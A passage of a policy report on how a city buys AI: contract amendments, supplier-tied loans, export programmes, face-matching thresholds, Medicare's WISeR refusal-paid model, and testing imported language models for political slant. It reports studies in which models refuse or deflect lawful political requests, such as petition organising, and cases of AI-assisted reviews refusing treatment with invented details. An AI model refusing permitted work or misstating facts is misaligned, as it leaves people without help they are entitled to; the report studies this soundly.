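A city can also acquire AI by changing an existing contract. Suppose the port city had ordinary traffic cameras under a contract worth 5 million, and the supplier offered to add face matching for 150,000. The EU directive allows a change without a new tender if its value is below both the directive's minimum and 10% of the original contract, and the contract's overall nature stays the same. At 150,000, or 3% of the contract, the addition is within both limits. It is arguable whether face matching changes the nature of a traffic contract, and a court would probably consider the question only if a rival complained.

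If the supplier includes the feature in a routine update at no charge, there may be no purchase for the law to regulate. The city's best protection is then the original contract, which can require the supplier to keep new AI functions switched off until a named official approves them in writing. The city can treat each request for approval as it would a new system.

### Loans tied to a supplier

A loan that names the supplier may also keep the public from learning its terms. Few people outside governments have read a Chinese loan contract, so most debate about these contracts has relied on guesswork. *How China Lends*, by Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, examines 100 of them, worth $36.6 billion in total, signed between 2000 and 2020 by Chinese state-owned lenders and governments in 24 developing countries. China Eximbank and China Development Bank were the lenders in 84 of the contracts. The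 full texts came from public registers, official gazettes and parliamentary websites. The paper compares their terms with those of 142 loans to Cameroon from 28 other lenders.

Every contract in the Chinese sample signed after 2014 contained or referred to a broad confidentiality clause, and most of these clauses barred the borrower from disclosing any terms unless the law required it. Only two of the 142 comparison loans had anything similar. Secrecy may be more common than this, since the researchers could study only contracts that had become public. These clauses cover the loan but do not necessarily cover the purchase it pays for. If the loan agreement names the supplier, though, keeping the agreement secret hides why that supplier won.

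Other clauses cover more of the borrower's policies. More than 90% of the contracts let the lender end the loan and demand immediate repayment after a significant change of law or policy in either country. A national ban on live face recognition might conceivably count if the loan had paid for the cameras. Every China Development Bank contract also allowed the bank to demand repayment if the borrower broke off diplomatic relations with China. The study doesn't test how lenders use these powers, and its evidence on enforcement is anecdotal. Clauses on policy change are standard in commercial loans too, but they have different implications when the lender belongs to a state that may have a view on the policy.

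The study's description of its sample mentions no surveillance project, so the study does not show directly what a loan for cameras contains. But each Chinese lender used its own standard form with all its borrowers, so a loan for a camera network from China Eximbank probably looks much like the bank's other loans. China Eximbank is one of the two lenders that dominate the sample, and it is the lender in Semafor's illustration of a $250 million surveillance loan.

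Procurement law offers limited help against such a loan. The WTO agreement exempts purchases funded by international loans whose procedures conflict with it, and most borrowers from these banks have not joined the agreement. The borrower can still ask for competition among firms from the lender's country. In Semafor's illustration, either Huawei or ZTE could build the command centre, and the government would do better to have both bid before it signed the loan.

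### Deals between governments

The United States promotes its AI abroad through the American SI (super intelligence) Exports Program, which it set up under a 2025 executive order as the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies offer packages that American officials present to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover hardware, data pipelines, AI models, security and applications. A package is presumed to have enough American hardware if at least 51% of the hardware's value is American. The owner of a model must normally be at least 51% American, and no member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

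The agency received 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026. The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups in mid-November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support on a single deal without offering all five layers. A chosen package gets priority in diplomatic introductions, export-control reviews and referrals for federal financing. Under the call for proposals, selection guarantees neither an export licence nor financing, and no foreign buyer has to choose the package.

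This gives the port city more freedom than a tied loan. The city can take one layer, compare the offer with others, or decline. If it must hold a competition, the American package has to compete like any other bid unless an exemption applies. But the conditions on ownership protect American interests, and none requires the seller to show the buyer its error rates or let the buyer inspect the model. The programme may also change less than its publicity suggests. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that Washington should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

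Governments also make agreements before any agency or city writes a tender. In November 2026 the United States made a partnership deal with Qatar that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars of advanced American chips, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Such a deal can narrow later choices about AI systems, because software has to run on the hardware a country already has. If the port city's national government has signed one, the city should read it before drafting its own requirements.

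## Writing the purpose into a target, a threshold and a price

Procurement law governs how the port city buys, but officials still have to turn the wish for fewer robberies into something software can do. They choose a proxy for the outcome, accept some data as a record of the proxy, judge how bad each kind of error is, set a threshold that reflects that judgment, and write a performance measure into the tender.

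Each step loses part of the original purpose. The city's proxy for catching robbers is finding people on the watch list when they pass a camera. This misses every robber the police have not yet identified, and counts finding a man who owes parking fines as a success. The data are the photographs on the list, which were mostly taken after arrests and so reflect past policing. The performance measure might be the share of listed people the matcher finds in a test. The supplier is then paid to match photographs, and could meet every target while robberies rise.

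Before it spends anything, the city can check the weakest step by finding out what share of last year's robbers were already on the list when they committed their robberies. If one in ten were, a perfect matcher could have led the police to at most a tenth of the robbers in time.

### When the proxy is wrong

A well-known case of a badly chosen proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. They wanted to find the sickest patients, but the developer had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the software's scores for about 50,000 patients at one large teaching hospital.

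The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. It predicted need much less well, because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick White patients, partly due to poorer access to care. At the score that put patients into the programme automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only the label. The highest-risk group was 14% Black when the label was total cost and 27% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

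The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It worked with the researchers to try a label that combined cost with health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to fix the algorithm or stop using it. Optum replied that the cost score was only one of several things doctors were meant to consider. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring health providers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

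The hospitals needed to know what the software predicted, and to compare its scores with a measure of illness that the developer had not used in training. A clause requiring accurate predictions would not have helped, because the predictions were accurate. A buyer can get both the information and the comparison by requiring each bidder to name the label its software predicts and to report results against a second measure that the buyer chooses. This is little extra work for the bidder if the data already exist, as they did here.

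### The threshold

Suppose the port city has accepted its proxy and the winning matcher can run at either of two thresholds, with Setting A the lower. The figures are for an ordinary day, when 200 of the 1,000,000 passers-by are listed.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed people found | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Listed people found | 180 | 150 |
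| Listed people missed | 20 | 50 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 15% | 60% |

Most of A's alerts are wrong because its 0.1% false positive rate applies to 999,800 people, while its 90% detection rate applies to only 200.

A tender that requires the matcher to find 90% of listed people rules out B, while one that requires half of all alerts to be correct rules out A. An official could write either requirement without noticing that it determines how many innocent passers-by the police will approach.

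A better method starts from the harm. Let *M* be the harm of missing a listed person and *F* the harm of a false stop, and assume for now that every false alert leads to a stop. Setting A does 20*M* + 1,000*F* of harm a day and setting B does 50*M* + 100*F*. A is better only if 30*M* is greater than 900*F*, so missing a listed person must be more than 30 times as bad as stopping the wrong person. Reasonable people could put the ratio well above 30 for a murder suspect and well below it for someone with unpaid fines. The city could therefore split the list and use A for the first group and B for the second, or leave the second group off.

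Officers will also dismiss some alerts after comparing the two photographs. If they reject two-thirds of the false alerts and none of the correct ones, A leads to only 300 more stops than B, and the critical ratio falls to 10. The city would have to measure how often officers actually reject each kind of alert.

The ratio also depends on whose harm counts. If each alert takes two minutes and police time costs 80 an hour, A's extra false alerts take up 30 hours a day and cost 2,400, or 80 for each additional listed person found. That figure leaves out the harm to the 900 extra people flagged each day. The police may give that harm little weight, so the elected council should set the ratio and publish it.

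The right threshold depends on the list. If only 20 listed people pass each day, A finds three more of them than B but still produces 900 more false alerts, so choosing A is justified only if a miss is at least 300 times as bad as a false stop. Neither setting would then meet a requirement that half of alerts be correct, though both would if 2,000 listed people passed. The police control the list, so a supplier could pass or fail this requirement without changing its software. It seems fairer to hold the supplier to the two error rates on an agreed test, with enough photographs to measure rare errors, and to make the city responsible for reviewing the threshold whenever the list changes much.

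A buyer that specifies none of this may get the supplier's default. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, to compare every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At the default confidence setting of 80%, it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should use a much higher setting, and later recommended 99%. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used the service told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set or use a threshold.

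British police had to make the same choice with an imported product. Forces search the photographs in the Police National Database with software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested it for the government, which published the results in December 2025. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a match for 0.04% of White people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Documents obtained by journalists at Liberty Investigates showed that police chiefs had raised the threshold for a match in 2024 to reduce this bias, then reversed the decision a month later when forces complained that they were losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

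The police were right that some of the lost matches were probably useful. But possible matches include wrong ones, so judging an algorithm by how many it returns will always favour a lower threshold. The police needed to know how many of the lost matches had been correct. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

### What the price rewards

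The supplier's reasons for preferring one threshold to another depend on how the city pays. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker or firm that divides its effort among several tasks when the buyer can measure only some of them. Paying more for a measured task encourages effort on that task and discourages effort on the others, because each hour spent on them gives up the chance to earn the higher pay.

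Suppose an hour of an engineer's time costs the port city's supplier the same whether the engineer improves the detection rate or deals with officers' complaints. If the contract pays a bonus for detection and nothing for handling complaints, the supplier earns more by spending every hour on detection, however small the bonus, and the complaints go unanswered. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract can be a flat fee with no bonus, even if the buyer can measure the other task perfectly. This assumes that the supplier will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, perhaps because its staff take pride in the work or it wants the contract renewed. That may not be true of a supplier that is about to leave the market.

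The result limits a remedy from the theory of incomplete contracts, which was to cut the supplier's payment by the amount that worse performance costs the city. That works when the city can measure the whole loss. If it measures only the people the system misses, the supplier can avoid deductions at no cost to itself by lowering the threshold, which causes the system to wrongly flag more passers-by.

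The city can do better by deducting points for both errors in the ratio it has already chosen. If it thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alert, it can deduct 50 points for each miss and one for each false alert. The supplier then loses 2,000 points a day with setting A and 2,600 with setting B, so it prefers A, as the city does. With a ratio of 10, the supplier loses 1,200 points with A and 600 with B, so it prefers B. The deductions should still be modest next to the fixed fee, because they don't reward image security or good training for officers, which the city also needs and can't easily score.

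### Paying for refusals: Medicare's WISeR model

The United States is now testing a much stronger incentive. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people over 65 or with disabilities, has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring approval first. That leaves room for waste, because doctors paid for each treatment earn more by ordering more. Spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, rose by nearly 700% in two years. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. In each state, one technology company uses AI to help review requests for about a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain. The software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal. If a doctor doesn't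 ask for approval, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), companies earn money when they refuse a request and nothing when they approve one. For each refusal, CMS takes the average that Medicare pays in the region for an episode of that treatment. It subtracts a discount for the share of claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors already refused in 2025, since the company did not cause those savings. The company receives 25% of the remainder, multiplied by 100%, 95% or 90% depending on its quality score. For example, if the average payment is $1,000 and the old refusal rate was 3%, a refusal earns the company $242.50 with the best quality score and $218.25 with the worst.

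CMS wants to reduce wasteful care, but it pays companies for requests that they refuse and Medicare never pays for. If a patient gives up because of the paperwork, the forgone treatment counts as a saving, whether or not it was necessary. The formula also doesn't subtract what Medicare spends on the patient instead. A New Jersey doctor described a patient with back pain who had gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time the approval came, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

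CMS argues that other terms, listed in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* and *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, remove the incentive to refuse valid requests. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times, and the company bears the cost of each review but is paid only once. The company loses its fee if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS audits decisions against Medicare's existing coverage rules, which the trial does not change, and gives inaccurate companies lower quality scores. It can also withhold payment or expel a company.

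These terms matter, but the financial penalty in them looks weak. A company that loses its fee after a successful appeal is back where it would have been if it had approved the request, less the cost of the review. If a refusal has an even chance of being reversed, the expected fee is still about $121, so the company gains from refusing if the clinician's time and any further reviews cost less than that. If the company also had to pay a charge of three times the fee on top of losing the fee, it would gain from refusing only when the chance of reversal was below 25%.

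Even that would work only if patients and doctors challenged wrong refusals, and most don't. According to the health-policy organisation KFF, patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12% of refusals by private Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, although the plans overturned more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed.

The quality score is also a weak incentive. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS for its records, points out that a low score cuts a company's pay by only 5–10%. A company with the worst score can make up the loss by refusing about 11% more requests. Expulsion is a much larger threat, if CMS is willing to remove a company mid-trial when each state has only one.

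The rules for exempting doctors create a similar conflict. A doctor who submits at least ten requests and gets 90% of them approved can skip the reviews, but the company that decides those requests earns nothing from exempt doctors. It therefore has a financial reason to keep doctors below 90%. Nothing published so far shows a company doing this.

### What has happened so far

Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, before and after the trial began. In the first six months, patients in the trial states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). The physician Levin-Scherz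 notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) that use of treatments outside the trial did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the trial caused the fall. He adds that the records were not restricted to Medicare patients, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

The researchers don't yet know whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The trial is supposed to answer this, but the payment formula already treats all of it as wasteful. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed, which could be because doctors were learning the rules or because a backlog was clearing.

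CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit was three. In Washington, CMS questioned one company's pattern of refusals. The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical decisions. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

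Figures on refusals are patchy. In Texas, the company initially approved about 62% of requests, and 84% after a physician's review, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%. Records EFF obtained show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. High refusal rates could mean that the companies are refusing requests to earn fees, that the treatments are overused, or that doctors were sending incomplete forms to a new system. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent review of a sample of refusals.

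Some of the complaints suggest plain error. A radiologist in Oklahoma recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but Humata, the state's contractor, refused the request, citing numbness. Doctors suspect that AI systems are inventing such details. Humata's head told KFF Health News that he had not heard of any such case, and that 88% of requests with adequate clinical support are approved immediately. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. It would have earned nothing on those requests, so the payment formula doesn't explain everything the companies did. The rushed start probably explains much of the rest.

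KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* expects the trial to have a modest impact on spending in its first year. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services, and their cost has risen mainly because of higher prices, which refusing requests does not lower. CMS has separately changed how it pays for skin substitutes.

Critics also object to who is deciding. The Government Accountability Office's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found in May that the trial was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the rule. The current government funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and Congress could use the next funding law to stop the trial.

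Medicare's ordinary contractors, which also review claims, are paid for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from a refusal but also have little reason to look hard for waste. CMS could have made the WISeR contracts less lopsided by paying companies a fixed fee per review, whatever the decision, and deducting for errors that auditors found in a random sample of approvals and refusals. The audits would catch some wrong refusals that nobody appeals, but the government would need enough clinicians to re-examine the cases, and their pay would come out of the savings.

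## Specifying how an imported general-purpose model behaves

The port city can hold its face matcher to two error rates because the matcher does one job. Suppose the supplier's language-model assistant, which writes up alerts for officers, must also answer residents' questions in several languages. Nobody can list those questions in advance, so two error rates won't cover the answers. The city can also adjust the assistant less than the matcher, because the developer settled most of the assistant's behaviour before the sale and sells much the same model to everybody.

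### Who has already shaped the answers

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives an advantage to governments that publish a lot of free text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of a large public training set for long passages that also appeared in some 730,000 articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then gave Llama 2, an American model, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

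Commercial American models show a similar slant. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. Waight and colleagues also tested models on 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their own borders. Answers in a country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government where the state controlled the media more tightly. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a government that controls its press could import an American model and get some of its own propaganda back. A contract cannot change pretraining that has already happened, but it can require the developer to describe the data, and the city can test answers in the languages its residents speak.

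Developers also train models to follow rules of behaviour, and some publish those rules. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. According to the company's *Our approach to localization*, the Model Spec applies everywhere OpenAI deploys its models and limits what a national version may change. A buyer could attach the published rules to the contract, so that departing from them is a breach. The buyer should also check whom each promise covers. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages (standing instructions) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A reseller that builds an assistant on the same model has made no such commitment, so the port city would need one from its supplier.

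The law of the developer's country can override the developer's own rules. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. The regulator audits compliance, and violations carry penalties under cybersecurity and data laws.

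Article 2 limits the measures to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. As worded, they wouldn't apply if the port city downloaded a Chinese model and ran it on its own servers for its own use. But a developer that also wants Chinese customers has to make the model comply, and it has little reason to train a second version for export. Although the port city can't release a Chinese developer from Chinese law, it can ask the developer to disclose what it changed to satisfy the Chinese government.

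A buyer has more influence over fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples. In early 2026, OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* reports that OpenAI chose fine-tuning over retraining to cut costs, and that one source said the UAE wanted the model's political line to be consistent with the monarchy's. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the global ChatGPT for the public and tell users when local law blocked an answer. Fine-tuning a closed model requires the developer's cooperation, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune a model with downloadable weights.

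The buyer can very easily change its standing instructions. The port city could tell its assistant to answer questions about all governments in the same way. But such an instruction usually can't override the developer's, and it can't supply facts the model never learned. The contract can at least give the city the right to read and veto every standing instruction the supplier adds.

### Testing what comes with the model

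The US government has tested whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models. The underlying rates were lower than that multiple might suggest. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

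The next model CAISI tested this way was Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's because CAISI had since added questions. CAISI also has an interest in the result. The Commerce Secretary announced the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and the test checked for Chinese narratives but not American ones. Buyers can't count on CAISI to repeat the test for each new model. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cover capabilities but include no political test.

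Academic studies find larger differences, partly because their questions are harder. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Prompted in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology doesn't explain it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is weak evidence that the rules matter, since it rests on one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish the cause.

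Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested how refusals change with the country a request is about. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the cities and the name of the government. They sent the same requests, in English, to four Chinese and four American models. The table shows the share each group refused.

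| Developer's country | Request set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, planned a petition for a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to help mobilise people in support of a government, so both organising and criticism triggered refusals.

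The middle column matters more to residents of the port city, because few of them will ask for help with a petition in Beijing. The Chinese models refused about a quarter of the requests set in a democracy. The American models refused none of these, including those set in Washington and Atlanta, so they were willing to help people organise at home. But they refused nearly a quarter of the requests about China. American models are therefore also cautious about China, though much less so than Chinese models.

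Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, with only the Chinese models. In 23% of the political answers, against 2% in English, the models neither refused nor helped, but hedged or sent the user to official channels. A test that counted only refusals would have missed these answers. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, whose answers were almost identical in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Perhaps these chatbots differed from the models in other tests because companies can add filters to their chatbots. Policy Genome also found differences between languages when it asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine, in an audit that StopFake summarises. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims.

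The port city also needs to know whether a restriction comes from the model or from the company that runs it. *InfoOps Bench (2026)* measured how often 19 models complied with requests based on different kinds of political claim. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests and 18% of those critical of China. Kimi K3's compliance dropped by 64 percentage points, but Moonshot's servers had blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests before the model could answer. Running the model itself would remove those blocks for the city, but not any restrictions in the weights. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, *R1dacted (2025)* found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 that researchers ran locally.

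Claude Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic, complied with 83% of the China-critical requests but only 70% of the benign ones. *InfoOps Bench* attributes this to general caution about politics. For a city's help desk, an assistant that avoids harmless political questions may be more of a nuisance than one that avoids questions about Tibet.

European models have had less attention. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About (2025)* compared how often American, European, Russian and Chinese models refused to discuss political figures. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, and Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. France's Mistral refused most often in Arabic. Some refusals were statements that the model had no information about the person, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove censorship.

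### The American "unbiased AI" requirements

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the language models US federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

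Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model. At a minimum, the vendor must supply its usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask about standing instructions, content filters, training done abroad, and any change the developer made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. This last disclosure would be the most useful to a buyer of imported models, and other governments could require it too. Agencies must treat the requirements as material to payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation.

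The rules have large gaps. Vought concedes that resellers can provide only what the developer will share. National security systems are exempt, and so are models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, though he recommends checking the open-source models before use. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

There is a reasonable case for such rules. An agency that uses a model to summarise public comments shouldn't acquire a slant that it didn't choose and can't see. Developers do sometimes steer their products. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged that a change to its software had pushed its chatbot, Grok, towards a particular political topic. The government, like any customer, may also choose what it pays for, and the order's requirements don't apply to what the same developers sell to others.

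The main objection is that nobody can verify neutrality. People who disagree about a question usually also disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and a truthful answer may please only one side. Governments also define ideology to suit themselves, and a different administration could define it differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has reworded its draft standard clause for AI since the first version. Venable (2026), a law firm, notes that the June draft dropped a reference to "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" but still defined the principles at length.

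Contractors object that they would be answering for other companies' models. The March draft asked them to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system followed the principles. In June, GSA removed the reference to commercial efforts, so contractors would have had to ensure that the system followed them, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. One industry coalition replied that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Hickok (2026), by contrast, criticizes the December guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. If vendors judge their own neutrality against a standard nobody can define, their promise is about as weak as a "responsible AI policy".

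Defenders of the order can reply that it forbids only intentional and hidden slant, which leaves evidence in training guidelines and standing instructions. An agency with those documents could show a breach without defining neutrality, but only a determined agency would get them. Independent testing would address Hickok's complaint, and CAISI has an agreement with GSA to support evaluation when agencies buy models.

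A better reply is to require consistency instead of neutrality, because a buyer can measure consistency. Vought's guidance mentions tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics, and Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how to build them. The port city could write pairs of requests that differ only in the country, party or religion they mention, and limit the difference in how often the assistant helps with each version. The test has to be large enough that chance alone is unlikely to exceed the limit. If the assistant refuses 10% of both versions, chance can produce a gap of about 6 percentage points with 200 pairs, but less than 3 with 1,000. A limit of 5 points would therefore be unfair to the supplier with 200 pairs but workable with 1,000.

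Consistency alone isn't enough, because an assistant that refuses everything is perfectly consistent. The city would also need to require a minimum share of useful answers. Some pairs also deserve different answers because the facts differ. For those, the city can grade answers against a few facts that any correct answer must contain, as Pan and Xu did. The contract probably can't settle the remaining disagreements, which are about emphasis and tone.

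### Replacing, retraining or building a model

If a model fails these tests, the simplest remedy is to choose another, and price is a weak reason not to. In the 2025 evaluation, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. DeepSeek has since become more competitive. In CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. Switching to the American model would multiply the bill by between 0.7 and 2.1. If the port city's assistant cost 100,000 a year to run, switching would add at most about 113,000 a year, or roughly 1% of what the city pays its supplier annually. The city would have to test the new model too, because it would come with its own developer's rules and country's laws.

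A buyer can instead fine-tune a model whose weights are downloadable. Taiwan began doing this in 2023 with its TAIDE project, partly to give its public bodies an alternative to chatbots that reflect Beijing's views. The project took Llama 2, trained it further on text licensed from local media and government agencies, and cost about $7 million. Because Llama 2 is an American model with little Chinese text in its training data, Taiwan avoided the harder task of removing a slant.

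The evidence on removing a slant is mixed. For *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by a Swedish government agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including models built on Chinese weights. None was completely free of Chinese official guidance, and the companies that had built on Chinese weights struggled to remove it. The study is qualitative and counts subtle framing as well as refusals.

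CTGT, an American company that sells customised models, found the opposite. It trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation, and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of them, while the new model described the evidence. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, notes that CTGT tested only one pairing of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. The findings may disagree because fine-tuning starts from the Chinese weights, with everything they contain, while a distilled model learns only from the answers its builder selects. CTGT was aiming for financial reasoning, so it may have selected few answers about politics. A buyer considering either method should run the paired test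 on the finished model.

The most expensive remedy is a national model. In 2023 the Dutch government committed €13.5 million to GPT-NL, which three Dutch research and public bodies are training from scratch. That is nearly twice what Taiwan spent, and more than a quarter of the port city's whole contract if its 50 million is in euros. Training a model from scratch gives a government control over every layer, including pretraining, which buying a finished model can't. But small national projects can't match the leading developers' capabilities. The UAE has developed its own language models and still turned to OpenAI, which Amrani (2026) found odd in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. The UAE probably did so because ChatGPT is better. A national model trained on the open web would also learn from any state media content there unless its builders filtered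 it out.

The value of controlling a model's politics also depends on who holds that control. Colville and colleagues cite cases in India, Malaysia and the UAE where local developers adapted Chinese models to censor human-rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights. A developer's published rules can limit what a government may order, as OpenAI's are meant to do, but a government that owns its model has no such limit unless its courts or legislature impose one.

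## Settling who decides what the system may be used for

Suppose dock workers in the port city strike in the second year of the contract, and the police want to add the organisers' photographs to the watch list. The software could find them as easily as it finds robbers. Three parties could claim the right to decide whether the police may do this. The supplier, or the developer behind it, can cite its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its system. The city can say that it paid for the system and may use it for anything lawful. The state that licensed the export can cite the licence's conditions. If the contract doesn't settle whose decision prevails, they will argue about it during the strike, when the police want an answer within hours.

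### The case for each claimant

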